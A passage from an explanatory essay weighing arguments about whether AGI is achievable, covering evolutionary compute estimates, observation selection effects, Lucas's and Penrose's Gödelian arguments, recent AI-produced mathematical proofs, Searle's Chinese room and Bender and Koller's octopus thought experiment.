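Both sides in this exchange choose historical examples whose outcomes they already know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts once dismissed a hundred proposed technologies and that engineers later built five of them. A writer arguing against sceptics could cite those five, while one arguing against enthusiasts could cite the other ninety-five, although most of them are dull and few people remember them. Since both writers could find examples whether or not AGI is feasible, the existence of a striking precedent is almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

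*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on If Anyone Builds It, a website about the dangers of AI, recalls that the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi whether he took chain reactions seriously. Fermi called them a remote possibility and, when Rabi pressed him, put the chance at 10 per cent. People remember this exchange because Fermi went on to build a reactor. If he was a good judge of such things, about nine in ten of the prospects he rated at 10 per cent came to nothing, and people don't retell those cases.

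Newcomen's steam engine disproves the sceptic's general rule that nothing can be built before it is understood. One counterexample is enough to refute such a rule, even if someone searched selectively to find it. But the engine doesn't help anyone estimate the probability of AGI, because to learn how often people succeed at things they do not understand, a historian would need a list of projects drawn up before their outcomes were known.

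### The evolutionary argument

Evolution is a more direct precedent than any engine:

1. Natural selection, which works without foresight or theory, produced general intelligence in human beings.
2. So producing general intelligence does not require a theory of it.
3. People can direct a search towards intelligence, whereas natural selection favoured whatever helped animals to reproduce.
4. So people can probably produce general intelligence too, and at a lower cost.

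Programmers can imitate natural selection with a *genetic algorithm*, which creates a population of candidate programs, scores each one on a task, copies the best with random changes and repeats. The training of neural networks is more directed still. A mutation is a blind guess, while the calculus used in training gives the direction in which to adjust every weight. (Applying any of this to computers also assumes that they can reproduce what makes a brain intelligent, which needs an argument of its own.)

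The weak point is the move to step 4. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two ways of defending it. The first is that computers will become fast enough to rerun evolution's search. The second, looser defence is that a problem solved by a blind process cannot be extremely hard, so clever engineers will solve it too. This looser defence needs independent evidence that engineers are good at problems of this kind, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that a person with enough confidence in engineers would not need evolution as evidence at all. How hard a problem is for evolution can differ from how hard it is for engineers. Engineers make radios, which evolution never did, but they cannot build a living cell from raw chemicals.

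### The cost of rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to rerun evolution by counting neurons. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, that makes 10^24 neurons, which they multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals. Simulating one neuron takes about a thousand arithmetic operations per second in a very simple model, over a million in an electrically realistic one, and up to ten thousand times more than that in a more detailed one. Models that lump neurons together could need as little as a thousandth of the computation of the simple model.

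They then estimated that a computer would need to perform 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second to replay a billion years of evolution in one year. (The low-end inputs they list multiply to about 10^34, so the lower figure may be a mistake.) The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16. Computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, so a century at that pace would add about fifteen powers of ten, barely enough to reach the bottom of the range.

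An engineer would not have to copy evolution's waste, however. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in contests between immune systems and parasites. Lethal mutations kept recurring, and cleverer animals often lost out because a larger brain needs more food and takes longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, but they had no basis for choosing among these figures. Their count also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which evolution did not have to do. A simple artificial world might be enough, but if the simulation had to be accurate to the molecule, nobody could ever run it.

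Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, also estimated how much computation evolution performed. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. According to the research institute Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any time, each performing as much computation as a nematode worm. The median estimate was about 10^41 operations in total, or about 3,000 per second for each animal over a billion years (3 × 10^16 seconds). Cotra gave only a 10 per cent weight to the hypothesis that training a transformative AI would take this much computation.

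In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked the figure another way. They calculated how much computation all the energy the Earth has received from the Sun could support at the efficiency of a human brain or a whole human body. Their upper bounds were 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 respectively. Their report is an unpolished draft, but both bounds are within a factor of five of the original figure, which is close for this subject.

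xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run with a published estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) listed it as the largest in September 2025, and Epoch AI still lists it as the largest known. Companies often keep such figures secret, so there may be larger runs.

| What the figure covers | Total operations |
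|---|---|
| Training Grok 4, as estimated by Epoch AI | 5 × 10^26 |
| One human brain from birth to age 32, at the 10^15 operations per second assumed by Cotra | 10^24 |
| Training a brain-sized network, according to Cotra | 10^32 to 10^37 |
| All animals with neurons, according to Cotra | 10^41 |
| The same, converted from the yearly rates of Shulman and Bostrom | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |

Cotra's evolutionary figure is 200 trillion times the Grok 4 estimate, while a human upbringing comes to about a five-hundredth of the Grok 4 estimate. (Cotra did not expect machines to learn as efficiently as children. According to Epoch AI, the training requirement that Cotra based on an upbringing was about 10^28.) Evolution and an upbringing differ so much because a newborn's brain already has a structure shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Nobody knows how much of that process a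 machine's designers would have to repeat. They may skip a good deal of it, because a language model learns from text written by people, whose brains are already the product of evolution.

Algorithms are also improving. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that they have recently made training about three times more efficient each year, whereas Cotra had expected an improvement of roughly 30 per cent. This supports the claim that people can search more efficiently than evolution did. But the figure measures progress on abilities models already have, and those they still lack might respond differently to better algorithms.

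### Why our own existence is poor evidence

Both versions of the argument assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce. The fact that we are here does not establish this, because of an *observation selection effect*: people can only observe a history that led to observers. Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if it happened on nearly every planet. On this reasoning, the fact that we evolved is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it is not evidence for either one.

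Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is right. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. According to the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads and only 1 per cent after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more people. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see the room number, so the two effects cancel and heads and tails end up equally likely.

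With self-indication, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because if it does, there are vastly more observers like us. This would support the evolutionary argument with almost no evidence from biology. But the same rule makes a person certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as they initially gave that idea any definite probability above zero. Anyone unwilling to accept this needs evidence beyond our own existence.

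### What other animals can still tell us

Any observer must have ancestors that became intelligent, but this does not guarantee that octopuses would too. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

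Learning and tool use are found in several evolutionary lines, which is evidence that evolution can produce them fairly readily, at least once nervous systems exist. If they were extremely improbable, we should expect to find them only in our own line. The likelihood ratio is therefore above 1, but there are three reasons to keep it modest. First, the brains of crows and octopuses may work in ways that cannot be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program cannot be extended into a general reasoner. Second, all these animals inherited something from the wormlike ancestor, and the evolution of its neurons may have been the improbable step. Third, no other living species has reached our level, although this is weaker evidence than it seems because humans occupy the niche that a second such species would need and may have helped to drive out their closest rivals.

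The timing of evolution favours the sceptic. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took a large part of the Earth's habitable period to appear. If it usually took far less time, we would expect to have arrived much earlier, and it would be a coincidence if the usual time matched the lifetime of a star. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer than a star's lifetime to evolve, so most planets like ours never produce it.

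But the same approach limits how many improbable steps there can have been. A step is *hard* if it would usually take longer than the whole habitable period. Among planets that complete *n* hard steps in time, the share that finish within the first 80 per cent of the period is about 0.8^*n*. Humans appeared at roughly that point. With seven hard steps, 21 per cent of successful planets would be as early as ours, and with twenty only about 1 per cent. So there were probably few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. A sceptic could still argue that this one step was extremely improbable, because the model limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each was.

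A design that took luck to find may still be easy to copy. Even if evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, engineers might not, because they can study brains that already have it instead of searching blindly.

Intelligent brains can arise without a theory of intelligence, however much luck that takes. Even if this happened on only one planet in 10^1000, it happened here, through a physical process that involved no understanding of the result. The evidence from animals and from the timing of evolution makes some kinds of extreme difficulty less likely for engineers, which is a reason to raise the probability of AGI a little. The computing estimates barely change that probability, because they range from well below the largest known training run to trillions of times above it.

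## Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds exceed machines

The evolutionary argument assumes that a computer could reproduce whatever makes a brain intelligent. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas thought that Gödel's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out, and the physicist Roger Penrose later tried to strengthen his case. If they are right, no digital computer can do everything a human mathematician can, however fast it runs and however it is programmed or trained.

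### A sentence that a system cannot prove

A *formal system* consists of a precise language, some axioms and rules for deriving one sentence from others, all explicit enough that a computer could check any proof. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its denial. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem. As slightly improved by later logicians, it states that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some sentences of arithmetic neither proved nor refuted.

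Gödel turned statements about the system into statements about numbers. Suppose the symbol "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2. The formula 0 = 0 then has the codes 1, 2, 1, and using these as powers of the first three prime numbers gives 2^1 × 3^2 × 5^1 = 90. Anyone can recover the formula by factorizing 90. A proof gets a number in a similar way, so whether a list of formulas proves a given formula becomes a question about numbers, which the system can express.

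Gödel also needed a sentence that refers to itself. The American philosopher W. V. Quine imitated his construction in English: "Yields an unprovable sentence when preceded by its own quotation" yields an unprovable sentence when preceded by its own quotation. If you put the phrase's own quotation in front of it, you get that whole sentence, so the sentence amounts to a claim that it is unprovable. Gödel used code numbers in place of quotation marks. For any suitable system F, he could construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly if F cannot prove it.

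If F proved G, some number would code the proof, and F could confirm this by calculation. F would then also prove that G is provable, which is the denial of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this result to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine follows definite rules, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system F.
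2. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce G.
3. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G is true.
4. So the machine is not a complete model of that person's mind.
5. The same goes for every other machine, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

An engineer could build a second machine with G as an extra axiom, but that machine would have a Gödel sentence of its own. Even a machine that kept adding such sentences forever would do so by some finite rule, so Gödel's method would apply to the enlarged system. Lucas described the dispute as a game in which his opponent names a specific machine and Lucas then finds a truth it cannot produce.

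Turing had already considered this objection in 1950 and replied that people make mistakes too, and that someone who outwits one machine has not outwitted them all. Lucas answered that he was not claiming minds are superior, only that a mind that can do even one trivial thing a given machine cannot is not that machine.

That is a fair answer to Turing, but it makes the argument much less relevant to AGI. Lucas accepted that people might build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and denied only that one machine could simulate every piece. A machine that did all of a mathematician's work except assert its own Gödel sentence would still do "about the full range" of cognitive tasks. For a network with a trillion weights, that sentence would probably be too long for anyone to read. Lucas also allowed that engineers might one day create a mind from a very complicated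 system of valves and relays, though he would not have called it a machine.

### What a person has to know

Most critics reject step 3. Gödel's proof establishes that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. To assert G outright, a person also has to know that F is consistent. A machine can manage the "if" part as well, because Gödel's reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside F, and F can itself prove "if F is consistent, then G". The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960. (It also explains Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. If it could, it would need only one more step to prove G.)

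People can often tell that a simple system is consistent. Hardly any mathematician doubts the consistency of ordinary arithmetic, whose axioms seem plainly true of the whole numbers. But this gives people no advantage over machines, since a machine that works in a stronger system, such as set theory, can prove that arithmetic is consistent and therefore prove arithmetic's Gödel sentence. Lucas's argument requires people to recognize the consistency of a system that captures everything they themselves can prove. Experts have misjudged much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, spent years on a system whose axioms he took to be truths of logic, until Bertrand Russell informed him by letter in 1902 that it contained a contradiction.

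Lucas knew about this gap. He conceded that nobody can give an absolute proof of consistency, but thought people can reasonably assert their own consistency on informal grounds. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people are selective about what they accept and withdraw contradictions when they notice them. Putnam had suggested to him in conversation that people are inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that human contradictions are more like a machine's occasional malfunctions.

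This is a good reason to think that people reason fairly reliably, but a poor one to think that a particular program spelling out every rule of a person's thinking will never produce a contradiction. Someone whose mind was machine F might also believe "I am consistent" without knowing that F describes him, and he could not then infer G from that belief.

In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas, C. H. Whiteley called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley's best-known example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true. Everyone except Lucas can consistently say so, but nobody would conclude that their minds work on a higher principle than his.

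Gödel's theorem also limits only what a machine can *prove*. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that theorems of this kind do not show how much intelligence a machine may display if it makes no claim to infallibility. Lucas concluded too quickly that his argument would still work against a fallible machine that corrected itself. A machine could declare any formal system consistent, then search for a contradiction and change its answer only if it found one. It would follow definite rules and end up with the right answer about every system, although its search could never confirm that an answer of "consistent" was final. Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold each analysed such trial-and-error procedures in 1965. There would still be a more complicated self-referring sentence, about the machine's final answers, that the machine could not correctly settle. But a person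 could assert that sentence only by knowing that everything the machine settles on is true, which is the same difficulty as before.

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are arithmetic problems that people can never solve by any proof they could find convincing. He believed that the mind surpasses machines, but did not think his theorem proved it. He accepted that there might be a machine equal to human mathematical intuition, though nobody could prove that the two were equal.

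### Penrose's version

Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and revised it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), where he based it on computations that never stop, such as a search for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers.

Number all the computations that take one whole number as input, and write C*q*(*n*) for computation *q* run on input *n*. Let A be a procedure that takes *q* and *n* and halts only if C*q*(*n*) never stops. When *q* and *n* are always the same number, A is a computation on one number, so it appears on the list, say at position *k*. When A is run on *k*, its calculation about C*k*(*k*) is the same calculation as C*k*(*k*). If it halted, C*k*(*k*) would never stop, which is a contradiction. So C*k*(*k*) never stops, and a person who has followed the reasoning knows this although A cannot establish it.

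The reasoning depends on A being *sound*, meaning it never gives a wrong verdict. Penrose therefore concluded that mathematicians do not discover truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. They might still use an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that nobody could recognize as sound, and he had to rule out both before he could say that mathematical insight is not computable.

To rule out an unsound algorithm, he pointed out that mathematicians correct their errors by their own standards. His argument concerned only what they would accept after thorough checking. To rule out a sound algorithm that nobody could recognize, he imagined engineers who build robot mathematicians. Even if the robots learned for themselves, the engineers would know the procedure that produced them, and that procedure would determine a formal system containing everything the robots would firmly assert.

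Putnam objected in a 1994 review that a program equivalent to a mathematician might be far too long for anyone to understand. Trained networks illustrate the problem. Their builders know the training procedure and can print out every weight but cannot prove that the network's answers are true, so a person can know exactly what a program is without knowing that it is sound.

In 1996 Solomon Feferman, a logician at Stanford University, found several technical errors in Penrose's account, but he did not think they settled the matter. His larger complaint was that the argument concerns a finished list of theorems and leaves out how mathematicians find proofs, through hunches, analogies and false starts. Even if some formal system yielded exactly the theorems people can prove, it would not describe how they think.

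Penrose had another argument, which he stated more clearly in his 1996 reply to his critics. Suppose that I am F. I trust my reasoning, so I then trust F, and I also trust F′, which is F with "I am F" added. So I conclude that F′ is consistent and that its Gödel sentence is true. But I reasoned from "I am F" to reach this conclusion, so F′ should be able to prove it, and by Gödel's theorem it cannot. Therefore I am not F.

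This version requires me to be certain that my own reasoning is sound, though I don't have to inspect F and find it sound. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that such certainty by itself leads to a contradiction, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. If he is right, the reasonable response is to give up the certainty. Penrose answered that he needed it only for a narrow class of statements, namely that some computation never stops. But Gödel sentences belong to that class, so the restriction does not solve the problem.

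### The search for a physical source

If insight is not computable, the brain must do something that no computer can imitate. Present quantum theory cannot explain this, because a digital computer can calculate the theory's predictions, however slowly. Penrose looked for an explanation in one of the theory's unsolved problems. A particle can be in a *superposition*, for example of two positions at once, yet a measurement always finds it in one of them, and physicists disagree about why.

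Penrose proposed that gravity makes superpositions collapse after a time of about ħ/*E*, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *E* measures how much the gravitational fields of the two alternatives differ. Larger objects therefore collapse sooner. He speculated that the outcome of a collapse is neither computable nor purely random. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, suggested that these collapses happen in *microtubules*, protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help give cells their shape. They proposed that collapses about 40 times a second produce moments of consciousness.

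Collisions with nearby molecules quickly destroy superpositions, a process called *decoherence*. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10^-13 seconds, while nerve cells take at least a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled a different superposition from the one in their theory. Their own figure was 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, still at least 250 times too short for their theory, and they relied on ordered water and other shielding to make up the difference.

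In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This is some evidence that anaesthetics act partly on microtubules, but not that microtubules contain lasting superpositions, since the drug could affect anaesthesia in other ways.

Even a lasting superposition would not be enough for Penrose. It might make the brain a quantum computer, but an ordinary computer can compute everything a quantum computer can, given enough time. In classifying objections to conscious machines, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish the need for a non-computable ability, which concerns what a system can do, from the need for quantum properties, which concerns what it is made of. Penrose needs the quantum process to supply the non-computable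 ability. Measurements alone could never establish this, because any finite list of results can be reproduced by some program. He would need a well-tested physical theory with non-computable consequences, and his proposal is still a guess at one. If there were such a theory, engineers might build a device that uses the same process, as Penrose acknowledged.

### What machine-made proofs add

Penrose also expected the lack of insight to show in practice. In *Shadows of the Mind* he gives a chess position in which White has far fewer pieces but is safe behind an unbroken wall of pawns. The computer Deep Thought, playing White, captured a rook with one of those pawns, which opened the wall and ruined its position. Penrose took this as a sign that the machine did not understand what it was doing. On this view, original mathematics should be very hard for computers.

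On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the best model solved about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected version. The corrected version had 43 problems instead of 50, a difference far too small to explain the rise.

Those problems had known answers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and presented them as progress on 372 open problems or groups of related results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

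The best check on the rest is Lean, a programming language in which a small program verifies every step of a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third of the results came with formal proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that by late November, about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's repository had them. OpenAI had said it would keep adding formal proofs, which may explain the difference. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

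OpenAI also released only the results it considered significant from the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wanted it to also publish the problems the model had failed to solve. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how often the model succeeds or where it tends to fail.

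A Lean proof can be flawless and still prove something other than what its announcement claims. A committee of physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, exists as rigorous mathematics. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the prize problem excludes this weak kind of existence. The formal proof of OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, whose team found the mismatch, still thinks the code contains a correct solution.

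The most thoroughly checked case came from a person and a machine working together. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He said he had guided Anthropic's model Claude towards the right approach and that Claude had surprised him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared it correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled it, several independent programs had checked the logic, and two others had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, soon released a draft guide to its mathematical methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean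 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). But a conventional written account was still missing on 26 November, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

None of this refutes Penrose's claim that insight is not computable. Sutherland's own check, which unwire.hk also describes, found that the main theorems in the Riemann proof use only Lean's three standard axioms. They are therefore theorems of one fixed formal system, and a computer can in principle find all of that system's theorems by listing every possible proof. Gödel's limit concerns sentences that the system cannot prove. Penrose never denied that machines could find the provable ones, so these results are about equally likely whether or not his claim is true.

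A defender of Penrose could add that many of the manuscripts look like mathematics without understanding. Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the model's proof came with a Lean certificate, but that she found much of the text unclear and that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by anyone. By contrast, when a general-purpose model from OpenAI disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

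But the practical limit that Penrose inferred now looks doubtful. Listing all possible proofs is hopeless in practice, since 50 symbols can form about 10^1699 strings of only a thousand characters, and the Riemann proof has 17 million lines. The models must therefore have some efficient way of choosing promising steps. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the computation needed to find ten earlier results would have cost about $2,000 at the company's prices for customers. Either computers can have mathematical insight, or they can do a good deal of original mathematics without it.

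A defender can still say that the models got their insight from the human mathematics they learned from. That may be true, but human mathematicians also learn from earlier ones, and a machine that can extend what it has learned to unsolved problems is not subject to the practical limit. It is less clear how far the result carries over to other kinds of work, because Lean can immediately check whether a proof is correct, and few of the tasks that AGI would have to do have such a quick and reliable test.

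## Searle's Chinese room and the claim that programs do not understand

Penrose expected a machine's lack of understanding to show in its chess and mathematics, but Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that it might never show. John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, was responding to claims about a program, built by Roger Schank's group at Yale, that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program had a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants, so it could answer that the man had not eaten the hamburger, even though the story leaves this out.

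Searle gave the name *strong AI* to the view that a computer with the right program literally understands stories. He had no objection to *weak AI*, which treats programs only as useful tools for studying the mind.

### A man who follows rules

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with two batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in the other. He knows no Chinese, so he can identify the symbols only by their shapes. People outside pass in a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the three batches are a script, a story and some questions, or that he is handing back answers. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. Outsiders find them as good as the answers he gives to questions in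 English. But he doesn't know what the Chinese sign for "hamburger" means, though he understands the English word.

The man does what a computer does when it runs the program. If running it does not teach him Chinese, Searle argued, it does not give a computer an understanding of Chinese either. The general argument has four steps:

1. A program is purely formal: it specifies operations on symbols by their shape, whatever they mean.
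2. Minds have meanings. A belief that it is raining, for example, is about the rain.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

Most of the dispute concerns step 3, which the story of the room is meant to support.

### Who would be doing the understanding

The most common objection, the *systems reply*, is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know the Chinese for "hamburger". Searle also argued that a stomach might count as understanding if processing information were enough.

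Having the man memorize the rules settles less than Searle thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block think the result would resemble two people in one head. If somebody asks the man in Chinese how tall he is and what he had for breakfast, the program produces answers that need not match his own height or breakfast, so if anyone means them, it is not the man. His ignorance of Chinese therefore does not show that nothing in his head understands it. Similarly, an English speaker's brain understands English even though no single neuron does.

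Searle's best response is that the only reason to believe in this second speaker is the quality of the answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He is right. The systems reply shows only that the man's report cannot establish step 3, which may still be true.

### Cameras and water pipes

Other critics agreed that a computer shut in a room understands nothing. In their *robot reply*, they proposed giving it a camera and limbs, so that it could find out what a hamburger is by handling one. Searle answered that a camera would only supply more symbols. The man could receive digits from the camera and hand back digits that moved the robot's legs, without knowing where the first came from or what the second did. Searle also pointed out that these critics had changed the claim, because they now required the right connections to the world as well as a program.

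Many philosophers accept that change because they think words get their meaning partly from causal links to the things they refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Jerry Fodor's reply that a man passing symbols along may be the wrong kind of link, but that this does not show every kind is wrong. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which kinds were right. Anyone who agrees with him has given up strong AI as Searle defined it, but can still hope to build a robot that understands.

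The *brain-simulator reply* supposes a program that reproduces every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The correct answers come out, but Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firings but leaves out the brain's power to cause understanding.

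Here the question is whether the pipes understand, so the man's own report no longer helps. The argument relies on a feeling that plumbing cannot understand. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared this to waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no light, and concluding that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low for them to be visible.

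The scale of the room may mislead people in a similar way. A language model that uses a trillion weights for each word performs roughly two trillion additions and multiplications to produce it. A man doing one of these per second would need more than 60,000 years per word, and few people have reliable intuitions about such a process. But even if the intuition that the room doesn't understand is unreliable, that isn't evidence that it does understand, so this exchange is also unresolved. Searle never identified the causal powers that matter. He called it an empirical question whether anything other than a brain could have them, like whether photosynthesis can work without chlorophyll.

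### What Searle allowed

Searle's argument concerns whether a machine running a program understands anything, not how well it performs. He assumed from the start that the man in the room gives answers that look exactly like a native speaker's. When critics combined the three replies into a robot that behaves just like a person, Searle agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, until people learned that it was only running a program. He also accepted that a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

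Searle compared a program that simulates understanding to a computer simulation of a rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. But many cognitive tasks produce information, and a simulation can produce that as well as the process it simulates. If the man in the room translated a letter, the recipient could read the translation and act on it.

If AGI means a machine that can do about the full range of cognitive tasks, Searle could be right on every point and AGI could still exist. The same is true of OpenAI's definition, which concerns economically valuable work. Whether his argument affects Hassabis's definition, which requires all the cognitive capacities that people have, depends on what counts as a capacity. If understanding in Searle's sense counts, no computer could qualify merely by running a program. His argument does not affect the definition if a capacity is whatever a system can demonstrate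 by what it does.

Accepting or rejecting Searle's argument should not change what test results we expect from machines. The argument therefore gives no reason to lower the probability of AGI, if AGI is defined by the tasks it can do. It gives no reason to raise that probability either, because Searle only supposed that someone could write the program.

Searle's view makes it hard to explain why understanding evolved. If understanding made no difference to behaviour, natural selection could not have favoured it, because creatures without it would have survived and reproduced just as well. Searle could answer that brains produce intelligent behaviour by understanding things, while programs produce it in some other way. This would be an objection to AGI only if the programs' way could not cover the full range of tasks.

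### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, made a claim of this kind about language models in their 2020 paper on natural language understanding (NLU), *Climbing towards NLU*. They left open whether passing Turing's test would show intelligence, but argued that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive version of the test.

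They used *form* to mean the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They defined *meaning* as a relation between form and something outside language, formally a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Understanding means getting from *e* to *i*. When somebody says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. A system that learns only to predict text is trained on many examples of *e* but none of *i*, so in their view it cannot learn how the two are related.

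They illustrated this with two castaways, A and B, who live on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say this in response to similar words. A is satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Then an angry bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it does not know what sticks or bears are.

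Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. One reply was "You're not going to get away with this!" Another advised punching the bear and running to the store. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". In five attempts it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that no pure language model could solve this problem. They used two more thought experiments to argue that a model trained only on Java code could not execute a program, and that a model trained on text and on unrelated, unlabelled photographs could not count the jumping dogs in a picture.

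GPT-2's blunders show little about larger models, but Bender and Koller also had evidence that some successes were illusory. Google's model BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. When other researchers added negated versions of the test items, so that particular words no longer gave away the right answer, BERT's score fell to chance. It had learned to use those words as a shortcut, like the network in the Dreyfus brothers' tank story.

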